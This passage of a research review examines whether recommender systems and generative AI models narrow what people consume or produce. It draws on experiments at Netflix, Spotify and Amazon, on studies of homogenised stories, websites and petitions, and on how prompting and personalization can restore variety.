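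Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every title's squared share. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The inverse of the index is an effective number of titles, so viewers' plays spread over the equivalent of about 1.2% more titles. The change is small, but it came from two months of routine engineering updates. The researchers all worked for Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommender spreads attention, but none of the updates targeted titles by popularity.

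| Experiment | Comparison | Within-person breadth | Differences between people | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Popular podcasts for the user's demographic group | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Lee and Hosanagar, shopping | No recommendations | Level or higher in some cases | Similar shoppers explored the same products | Rose |
| Aridor and colleagues, film and television | The same recommender without updates | 1.2% more distinct titles per user | Not measured | Fell |

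The algorithms also differed. Suggestions based on purchases tend to offer items that go with the purchase, such as a lamp for someone buying a tent, which leads shoppers into new categories. They also concentrated sales more than suggestions based on views did. Spotify's network looked for the podcasts that best fitted a person's taste in music. Lee and Hosanagar's review of earlier work includes a third design, which matches products by their attributes and ignores sales. Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues had found that with this design, total sales became more diverse while different people's purchases overlapped more.

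### Why recommenders favour hits

The retailer's system was a collaborative filter, software that recommends what people with similar histories have chosen and needs no information about the products themselves. A simple version might count how many buyers of a tent also bought each other product. If 300 of them bought a bestselling lamp and four bought a specialist stove, it recommends the lamp, even if only five people own the stove and four of them have the tent. The lamp then gains more buyers, which makes the system more likely to recommend it again. Shoppers with similar histories also get similar lists, so they tend to discover the same products. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) used a model and simulations to predict, well before the retail experiment, that individuals could choose from a wider range of products while total sales became concentrated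 on fewer of them.

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to suggest popular works more often than users' tastes justify. In Aridor and colleagues' model, each user has one title that suits them best, which the system finds with some probability and otherwise replaces with a superstar. Popular titles generate a lot of data, so the system rarely fails to find a user's best title when it is a hit, but fails far more often for users with less common tastes.

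Suppose that a superstar suits 50% of users best, a moderately popular title suits 35%, and a niche title suits 15%. If the system identifies 60% of the second group and 10% of the third, it recommends the superstar to

50% + (0.4 × 35%) + (0.9 × 15%) = 77.5%

of users. Improve its accuracy for the middle group to 80%, and the superstar's share of recommendations drops to 70.5%, while the middle title's rises from 21% to 28%. The niche title stays at 1.5%. This is the pattern that Netflix observed, and it suggests that some of the concentration in older studies came from weak inference. A better recommender can undo part of it without anyone aiming for diversity. It won't do much for works with almost no audience, because they leave too little data to learn from.

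The model assumes that moderately popular titles gain most, because superstars already reach their audience and very few people prefer any given niche title. A less mature recommender, or one on a smaller platform, might behave differently.

### Does engagement cost diversity?

Holtz and colleagues describe their result as an engagement-diversity trade-off, in which a recommender that aims only to increase listening succeeds but reduces its breadth. This could hurt a company if narrow listeners are more likely to leave. Anderson and colleagues compared Spotify users who listened a similar amount and found that those with broad taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to quit within a year. Free users with broad taste were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers. Neither figure establishes that breadth keeps people on the service, since someone who loves music may both listen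 widely and keep paying.

Netflix's updated recommender increased both engagement and diversity, at least in total consumption. Viewing hours rose by 0.37% and the number of distinct titles per user by 1.2%, while plays became less concentrated. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, ranking titles by popularity did badly on both measures. Recommending titles at random reduced engagement by 16% and hardly increased diversity, perhaps because people ignore suggestions that don't interest them.

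The trade-off seems to be mainly between engagement and the range of works each person consumes. A system that matches people more closely to their tastes can narrow that range while spreading the total audience over more works. This may depend on the setting, because more distinct titles can still mean more titles of one kind, and Aridor and colleagues did not report whether the variety of genres each person watched changed.

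### Retraining on its own effects

Experiments of two weeks or two months can't show what happens when a recommender keeps retraining on choices it helped to cause. Most evidence on that feedback loop comes from simulations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started with real Amazon purchase histories and simulated two more years of shopping, with monthly retraining. As shoppers followed recommendations more often, each spread their purchases more evenly, but under most algorithms total sales became more concentrated. The effect on overlap between shoppers depended heavily on the algorithm. Compared with no use of recommendations, full use raised overlap by 110% with one algorithm and lowered it by 33% with another. The algorithm that lowered it was also the most accurate of those tested, which is at least consistent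 with the Netflix finding.

Four months later, a follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), reinterpreted part of this. It added listening histories from the music service Last.fm and tracked breadth month by month. At the end of the two years, simulated users who relied more on recommendations generally still had more even consumption, especially in music. But everyone's consumption had become less even over time, however much they relied on recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory.

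That conclusion seems too strong. The decline also occurred when nobody followed any recommendations, so the recommender can't be its only cause. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were general bestsellers and another 40% were their own past favourites, which would probably narrow anyone's choices. Comparing levels of reliance isolates the recommender's effect, and consumption was usually more even when users relied more on recommendations.

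People can spread their listening evenly without listening broadly. Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with a Gini coefficient computed over only the items each person had consumed, so someone who plays only two artists, equally often, counts as perfectly diverse. With one of the algorithms on the Last.fm data, listeners redistributed their plays among artists they already knew, and hardly anyone discovered new ones.

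Recommendations had a much smaller effect on the overlap between users in music than in shopping. On the Amazon data, three of the eight algorithms more than doubled that overlap when users went from not relying on recommendations at all to relying on them completely. On the Last.fm data, the largest increase was about 15%. Music listeners had far more to choose from (9,254 artists for 366 users, compared with 1,448 items for 1,021 shoppers), and the most popular tracks gained plays mainly from people who were already listening to them.

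### Recommenders that generate codes

Some newer recommenders, such as Kuaishou's advertising system, generate a string of codes and then look up the existing item that the codes stand for. This is a step towards generating the work itself, so it matters whether these recommenders make the feedback loop better or worse. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two such recommenders with two conventional ones on Amazon office products and toys. The users were AI agents, one for each of about 4,900 office shoppers and 19,400 toy shoppers, with profiles based on real purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked one of five recommended products, and the recommender was retrained on the picks.

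All four recommenders tended to narrow the categories that users saw, but the two code-generating ones usually did so more slowly. On office products, they also kept users' lists more distinct. Yang and colleagues measured overlap as the number of products two lists share divided by the number of different products on both, so two lists of five with one product in common score 0.11. After 15 rounds, average overlap for office products was 0.223 and 0.138 with the conventional recommenders and 0.108 and 0.064 with the code-generating ones. On toys, one code-generating recommender had the lowest overlap of the four, at 0.014, but the other had the highest, at 0.057.

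Diversity could also shrink among the codes, with a few accounting for more and more of what the system generated. Codes derived from patterns of shared purchases narrowed recommendations more than codes derived from product descriptions, presumably because those patterns already reflect popularity. Larger models kept more codes in use.

The simulated shoppers had to choose from five products every time. They couldn't search, leave or hear about a toy from a friend, all of which would weaken the loop for real people. They also all ran on the same language model. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model agreed about songs far more than people did, so the simulation may exaggerate convergence. The ranking of the four recommenders is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, since all four were tested on the same simulated shoppers.

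### Audits of short-video feeds

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two people using short-video apps, trained an AI agent to imitate each, and had the agents browse feeds on real apps. On Bilibili, a Chinese video service, the agents used new accounts. After 800 interactions, the number of categories in a run of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

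Some narrowing is inevitable on a new account, because the platform has no data on the user at first and has good reason to recommend a bit of everything. The audit shows the feed moving away from that starting point, but it doesn't show that people end up with less variety than they had before they joined. It also covers only two personalities.

Zhao and colleagues then tested how easily the feed would change direction. After an agent had watched 400 videos in character, they reversed its behaviour for another 400, so that it lingered on videos it would have skipped and skipped those it would have watched. They compared the video categories in the two phases using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is higher when the change is bigger.

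| Platform | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

All three feeds responded, though not completely. On Bilibili, the first agent's share of comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% and music took over. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, hardly changed for the second agent. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of an agent that hadn't changed its behaviour, because any feed drifts somewhat over 400 videos.

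### From choosing works to making them

The effect of personalized generation also depends on what it replaces. Generated songs may make listeners more different from one another if they replace a chart that everyone follows, but more alike if they replace music that people found by themselves. On streaming services, they would probably most often replace an already personalized playlist, and neither the Spotify trial nor the retail trial tested that case. The Netflix experiment comes closest because it compared two personalized systems, but both chose from the same catalogue.

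Generators also learn from data pooled across users, but one that knows little about a user would fall back on a popular style rather than a popular title. Generation could help people whose tastes combine common features in unusual ways. Netflix can recommend a slow courtroom comedy only if one exists and enough other people have watched it for the recommender to learn whom it suits. A generator could in principle learn about courtrooms, comedy and slow pacing from separate works and combine them. It would have more trouble with a feature that is itself rare, such as the singing style of a small region, because data on that feature would still be scarce.

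Measures based on shared items work poorly for personalized generated music, because a private song has only one listener. Results based on categories and codes are more useful. They suggest that a generator optimized for engagement could narrow the range of music each person hears, as Spotify's recommendations seem to have done, and perhaps narrow it further, because it can keep making songs that fit the listener's taste.

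The analogy between recommenders and generators is weakest on the supply of works. In all these studies, people had already made the podcasts, films and toys, and the recommender only affected who came across them. A recommender that rarely suggests jazz doesn't remove existing jazz records, and a Spotify user can still find them through search. When a model generates the music, the variety available depends on what the model tends to produce and what its users think to ask for.

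## Do generative models give different people similar works?

If thousands of people ask one model for a song about a breakup, they may get similar songs. Most of the evidence comes from language models, whose answers to the same request tend to cluster around a few common ones. The most common answers are often the same across models from different companies. It is less clear how large the effect is and whether it extends to ideas as well as wording.

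### Why outputs cluster

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, which it learns to do from a very large collection of human writing. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that this favours conventional work, because training rewards the continuations that were most frequent in the data. This affects subjects as well as style. People write about love and family far more often than about more complicated feelings, so the model does too.

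But a model doesn't reduce variety just by reproducing the frequencies of human choices. Suppose that half of all writers who look for a metaphor for time choose a river, 30% choose a thief and 20% a weaver. If a model copied those shares exactly, its users' metaphors would be as varied as the writers'. They would be more uniform only if something made the model choose the river more often than writers do.

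Post-training can do this. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best solution is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Raters also tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, calls typicality bias. Suppose that raters consider the three metaphors equally good but give each a bonus for familiarity of α log p_old(y). The formula becomes

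p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, training squares each metaphor's share and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The river metaphor's share rises from 50% to 66%, and the weaver metaphor's falls from 20% to 11%, even though nobody thinks the river metaphor is better.

Averaging people's ratings can also narrow a model's outputs. If 60% of people prefer story A and 40% prefer story B, A gets the higher score, and with enough training the model gives A to everyone. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed. The scores from reward models, which are used to train generative models, matched the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that training on such scores leads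 a model to overvalue one of several answers that people like about equally.

The last step is sampling, in which software picks from the options according to their probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it uses the probabilities as they are, while a lower temperature favours the likeliest options. A temperature of 0.5 squares the shares again, which takes the river from 66% to 87%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the likeliest options until they cover a chosen amount of the probability. At 90%, the weaver would now disappear altogether. (Real systems apply these settings to one fragment of text at a time, so their effect on a whole story is harder to calculate.)

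Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) reviewed earlier research in *Narrowing the Horizon* and found that, of these causes, studies most consistently identified post-training as the main driver. They also point out that some narrowing is desirable, since post-training is supposed to make answers more accurate and less toxic.

### Mass appeal and kitsch

Klinge and colleagues go further and argue that generative models systematically produce kitsch. They take their criteria from the philosopher Tomáš Kulka, who says kitsch appeals to emotions that nearly everyone shares, has a competent but conventional form that makes its subject instantly recognizable, and adds little to what people already associate with that subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet is an example. Training on human text gives outputs their conventional form and probably their emotional appeal. Training on ratings then selects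 for whatever most people like, which Klinge and colleagues call "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal."

They tested part of the argument with ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduced each story to a premise and then wrote a new story from the premise without seeing the original. Readers compared the two and chose the kitschier one. In the main study, with 101 participants, 59.5% of the choices went to the AI story, but the answer depended heavily on what people meant by kitsch:

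| What the reader meant by kitsch | Readers | Chose the AI story as kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged content | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

Readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more, which fits the idea that kitsch is popular. The comparison is demanding because the human stories had won prizes, unlike most human fiction. It also measures how conventional the stories seemed rather than how similar they were to one another, and sentimental stories can have very different plots.

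The argument does help explain why convergence could go unnoticed. If a hundred people each get a conventional story that they enjoy, none of them has a reason to complain, and only someone who reads all hundred stories would notice the loss of variety.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known experiment on AI and variety found that AI help made individual stories more creative but made the stories as a group less diverse. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone. Others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence starting idea, either once or up to five times, and 88% of them did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

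Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable a story seemed) than stories by people who wrote alone. Stories by writers who could get one idea scored 5.4% and 3.7% higher. Almost all the benefit went to people who had done poorly on a separate test of verbal creativity. Five ideas raised ratings of how well written a story was by up to 26.6% among the least creative writers, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

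Doshi and Hauser measured a story's similarity to the others in its group as the cosine between its embedding and their average embedding, multiplied by 100. Access to one AI-generated idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for stories that people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Writers given ideas seem to have anchored on them, since their stories were about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than stories by people who never saw one.

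The effect is modest but has held up fairly well. The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer, and that alone could make them look more alike, as Liu and Shu showed for other texts. When Liu and Shu controlled for length using DeBERTa, one of the networks whose results length had skewed on Reddit comments, a smaller increase in similarity remained, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.06).

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people asked for ideas and then wrote the stories themselves, but some tools suggest text without being asked. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans and gave about half of them an autocomplete tool that ran on GPT-4o. Whenever a writer paused for a tenth of a second, the tool fetched a suggestion that the writer could accept with the Tab key.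 Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks off.

The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. They changed some of the content, such as which foods people wrote about, and led Indians to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The tool sped up the Americans' writing more than the Indians'. The groups were small, with 24 to 36 people in each combination of country and tool, and the study covers one model. But it shows that two groups can become more similar because one moves towards the other's habits, which an average similarity score would miss.

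How similar people's works are seems to depend a great deal on how much they leave to the model. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with the AI. In the first, the AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited, and the student could only approve or reject its work. In the second, the student came up with the idea and outline, and the AI drafted and edited. In the third, the student and the AI collaborated throughout.

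The stories were least varied, in both genre and meaning, when students only approved or rejected ChatGPT 3.5's output. Those students were also less satisfied than students who collaborated throughout, and their stories improved less. Current models are far better, so the quality results may no longer apply. The result on variety seems more likely to hold for newer models, because students who supply their own ideas make the stories differ, however well the AI writes.

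### Seventy-three websites from one tool

A request for a personalized work may be only a sentence long, leaving the model to decide nearly everything else. Something similar happens when people describe a website for an AI to build. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 promotional websites that graduate students made with Lovable, a service that turns plain-language requests into working sites. Each student worked for a different real business, such as a bakery, a gym or a nail salon, and the grading rewarded original design that avoided a generic AI look.

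Boussioux and colleagues used a vision model to convert each homepage into an embedding, then grouped the embeddings. In their main analysis, 64 of the 73 sites (88%) fell into six visual types. Other reasonable settings gave anywhere from three to twelve types. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average similarity between two sites was 23, while the typical site had a near neighbour with a similarity of 49.

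Recordings of nine students at work suggest a reason for the similarity. The students often left things they had just said aloud out of their prompts, and they judged the results quickly, with words such as "good" or "cute." Only 3.4% of 440 such judgments mentioned originality. In a survey of 58 of the students, those who felt more in control or more satisfied had not made more distinctive sites. Each student sees one finished site and can't easily tell that a classmate's bakery site looks much the same.

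However, the study has no comparison group of sites made without AI, so it can't show that Lovable caused the clustering. Small-business websites often share a layout for good reasons, and the students had all attended the same three-hour lesson. Web design was also becoming more uniform long before AI tools, as designers used the same software libraries and adapted pages to phones. A fair test would have people build sites for the same 73 businesses, some using one of several AI tools and others using none.

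Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, give an example that is harder to explain as good practice. Japanese websites tend to fit a lot of information on a page, but AI tools produced a sparse layout for a Japanese site and justified it as a cultural preference. Shin and colleagues suggest that tools should ask about such assumptions and offer alternatives before finishing a design, although they haven't measured whether this would help.

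### The same words or the same ideas?

A shared style may matter less if people still have different things to say. In the Kaggle contests that Burtch studied, for example, the surface of the code converged without a detectable change in approach. Competitors' choices of machine-learning algorithms did not converge. The arrival of newcomers who rely on AI can't fully explain the surface trend, because the code of people who had competed before ChatGPT also converged.

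Burtch's explanation is that people delegate some choices and keep others. A contestant might tell an AI assistant which algorithm to use but say nothing about how to name the variables. The model fills in whatever is missing, and tends to fill it in the same way for everyone. The explanation also fits Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, where variety was lowest when students delegated everything.

AI may have had some effect on the approaches too. Burtch estimated how much of the code in each contest came from AI by looking for AI-written comments. In contests where the AI share was ten percentage points higher, surface distance between programs was lower by 0.017 and distance in approach was lower by 0.009, a weaker but statistically significant association. Contests also reward people for finding a method nobody else has tried, whereas someone who asks for a bedtime story usually doesn't care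 whether another family gets the same plot.

There is some evidence of a similar split in prose. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that AI use made writing more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. Prose is harder to divide this way than code, though. A news report can keep its content when its style changes, but much of a poem's value is in its exact words.

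An AI tool that drafts petitions on Change.org from a short description of a cause had a large effect on their wording but no clear benefit. The tool became available in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it reached Australia, so Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) could compare the countries in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They collected 1.5 million petitions and estimated that AI wrote over half of those from the eleven weeks when only the first three countries had the tool.

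Average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. The typical petition also grew by 54 words, or 49%, and became about one and a half school grades harder to read. "Implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where the most frequent verbs had been short ones such as "stop" and "let." The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve. But independent raters judged petitions by people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

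The null result concerns signatures and comments. The texts themselves did become more alike, so the study doesn't support the claim, sometimes based on it, that AI-written text has little effect. The 23% figure may be too high, because Liu and Shu list the petition study among those in which a change in length could distort the similarity score, and a 49% increase in length is large. But the shift in vocabulary, which doesn't depend on embeddings, also suggests that the texts became more alike. The lack of a measured effect on signatures may be because people sign when they care about the cause, or because a persuasive style stops being an advantage once half the petitions have it.

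### Does changing provider help?

Each of these studies involves a single model or tool, or doesn't distinguish between several. If different companies' models tended to produce different works, people could still get variety by using different providers. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 real requests from chatbot users, all of which allowed many good answers. They sent each request 50 times to each of 25 leading models from several companies.

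A model's answers to the same request were very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. More surprisingly, different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

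*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these results and found the effect smaller than it looked. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with answers to unrelated requests, which have a cosine of only about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having an AI model label the ideas and by clustering the embeddings.

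| Pairs of answers | Cosine above 0.7 | Cosine above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, different ideas (AI labels) | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

(The last row comes from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. With ordinary sampling, the figures were at least as high.)

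A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism and describe the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted metaphors, which let them measure similarity without embeddings. They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, so two people given random answers from that set would both get a river about 65% of the time. No other metaphor appeared in more than a fifth of the answers. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the less common answers included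 a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher.

Nobody knows how these figures compare with what people would write. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and if 80% of people would also choose it, the models are only matching human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Without a human baseline, the comparison between models is more useful. Two models from different companies gave answers nearly as similar as two answers from one model, so changing provider would add only a little variety.

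Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may train on overlapping data or on text generated by other companies' models, but they did not test either explanation. In Music Lab, each world had its own hits because different songs got ahead by chance. The audiences of competing AI providers might not diverge in this way if all the providers' models tend to produce similar works from the start.

### Are newer models more varied?

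Models have improved in other ways, but their answers haven't clearly become more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly used newer models than the original study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though companies have since released others. When they requested metaphors, two answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different requests, so a modest increase or decrease in variety could have gone unnoticed.

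The difference in metaphor counts between older and newer models isn't strong evidence that models are becoming more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the same labels to answers from 43 of the original study's models and found a river in 90.2% of them, compared with 80.5% for the newer group. But some of the newer models offered several metaphors, and among the newer group's answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%. The remaining difference of five points could reflect the fact that the two groups come from different companies and received slightly different wording.

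### Getting variety back

The easiest way to get more varied works is to change the request. In a popular method called verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for several answers and the probability of each ("Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities"), and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that a model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but describes a range of jokes when asked for several.

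However, asking for the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, using questions that have many correct ones. With GPT-4o, one answer covered 6% of the possibilities. A plain request for up to ten answers covered 48%, and verbalized sampling covered 47%. With up to 50 answers, the plain request covered 90% and verbalized sampling 84%. With a small Llama model, the two methods were roughly equal. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list. Listing many countries or colours is easier than writing many good stories, so the gains may be smaller for creative work.

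Telling the model what kind of variety to aim for can also help. Jain and colleagues have the model classify the request, then ask for answers that differ in tone, genre, theme or structure if the request is for creative writing. They don't ask for variety on factual questions. On the time metaphor, this increased the spread of answers 1.7 times for GPT-4o, 3.5 times for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.6 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Spread here is the area the answers cover on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such maps capture only 25–41% of the variation in this kind of data, and a few unusual answers can enlarge the area a lot.

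Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt on twelve topics, and all five made the answers' embeddings more varied. The strongest, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, nearly tripled the effective number of dimensions along which the pooled answers varied, from 44 to 120. The effect on ideas was much smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that an AI judge could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the more unusual metaphors were any good.

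A provider could add such instructions to every request, so users wouldn't have to know about them. It could also change the training. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that reward a model for rare but successful answers, or for answers that differ from one another in wording or meaning. In principle, this addresses the cause more directly, because it offsets the extra credit that raters give familiar answers. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original Hivemind study called for changes in training without showing that any of them worked. Specialized models may be a third option. In tests on climate questions, Peter and colleagues found that they can help preserve a wider range of perspectives. One of the models tested, ClimateGPT, was trained specifically for the subject.

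Remedies that treat every user alike may also do little to make different providers' outputs less alike. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, the rewordings reliably made each model's answers more varied, but they increased the differences between models by less and, on one of three measures, not at all. If every provider told its model to avoid clichés, users might see fewer of them, but the models might still share many of the same alternatives.

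## Does tailoring a model to each person restore the differences?

Personalization can push users' results in different directions, whereas telling every user's model to avoid clichés pushes them all the same way. A model with data on two listeners can make slow folk for one and fast techno for the other. Whether the songs differ as much as the listeners' tastes depends on how far the data moves the model from what it would make without it.

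### How much of a person's taste gets through

As an illustration, suppose that songs differ only in tempo. A provider's model makes songs at tempo m by default, and person i likes tempo t_i best. The model gives that person a song at

x_i = (1 − w)m + w·t_i,

where w is the weight on the person's taste. If w is 0, everyone gets the default, and if w is 1, everyone gets exactly what they like. With a default of 120 beats per minute and a w of 0.5, a listener who prefers 80 gets 100, and one who prefers 160 gets 140. The gap between them shrinks from 80 to 40. Variance depends on squared distances, so

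Var(x) = w² · Var(t),

and a w of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the variance in people's tastes. Even a w of 0.7 leaves only about half.

If the listeners used to find their own music, the tailored songs have cut the variance between them by three quarters. But if they all used to play the same hit, the variance was zero, so the tailored songs have made them less alike.

A model might behave this way even if nothing is wrong with it. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, analyse an AI that knows how tastes are distributed in the population and receives a noisy description of one person's taste. The output with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average of the description and the default, and the weight on the description is

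w = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_U²),

where σ_A² is the variance in tastes that the AI expects and σ_U² is the noise in the description. A vague request has a lot of noise, so the result stays near the default. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than tastes do, and that the loss grows as it takes people more effort to explain what they want. The biases of post-training would come on top of this.

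Noise in people's descriptions also creates differences between outputs. If everyone's description is equally noisy and w is 0.5, the outputs have half the variance of people's tastes. Only half of that output variance, or a quarter of the variance in tastes, comes from taste, and the rest comes from misunderstanding.

People in the model also choose how much to explain about their tastes. Those with common tastes accept the default because it nearly suits them, those with more unusual tastes make the effort to describe them, and those with the most unusual tastes make the work themselves. The output fits worst for people whose tastes differ noticeably from the default, but not enough to be worth explaining. Stored memory and viewing histories should help this group most, since they convey taste without extra effort.

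The model of Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, also lets people's own writing styles drift towards the AI's. If everyone feels the same pull λ towards a shared model, the distance between any two writers eventually shrinks to 1 − λ times the distance between their preferred styles. Retraining the shared model on its users' writing moves the common norm but leaves those distances the same. With personalized models, the factor is

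(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ),

where ρ is the share of each model's new training data that comes from its own user. With a λ of 0.5, a shared model leaves half the distance and a quarter of the variance, as in the tempo example. If two thirds of the new data is personal, three quarters of the distance and 56% of the variance survive. The differences survive in full only if ρ is 1, so that each model learns from nobody but its user. Providers have good reason not to do that, because one person's data is sparse.

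### What digital twins suggest about the weight

No one seems to have measured w directly for songs or stories. The closest large body of evidence comes from digital twins, language models that are given data about a real person and answer questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

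The twins' answers were less spread out than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the person's, but only 0.175 away from the same model's answer with no personal data. It was 0.132 away from the answer of a model given only 14 demographic facts about the person. Adding hundreds of the person's other answers therefore changed the model's responses little compared with giving it only demographic facts such as age, sex, income and politics.

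In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), Ahn, Mao and Lee re-analysed Peng and colleagues' data and three other datasets. In three of the four, the typical standard deviation of the models' answers was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human figure. In the fourth, a political survey, it was 99%. If all of that spread reflected real differences between people, w would be about 0.5 to 0.6 in the first three.

Tailoring a model to each person doesn't restore most of the differences. In Peng and colleagues' study, the correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' averaged only 0.20. Multiplying that by 0.63, the ratio of the twins' spread to people's, gives a rough slope of 0.13, so someone who answers ten points above average has a twin about 1.3 points above the average twin. People's own answers also change from one month to the next, and allowing for this would raise the slope to perhaps 0.2.

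Fine-tuning can make a model's answers vary more while making them fit individuals less well. Peng and colleagues had also trained a model on participants' earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human level but made it worse at predicting who would give which answer. Ahn and colleagues split each person's stable differences from the average into a general tendency to answer high or low and a much larger part specific to the question, such as a fondness for opera in someone who dislikes most other music. After fine-tuning, the share of variance that the model recovered from the question-specific part fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

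A provider could therefore restore between-person difference almost completely and still give people the wrong works. If it randomly redistributed the songs made for a thousand listeners among them, between-person difference and pool variety would stay the same, but hardly anyone would get a song that suited them. Similarly, Castro and colleagues expect that if the AI sampled from the range of plausible tastes instead of giving its best guess, outputs would vary more but fit less well.

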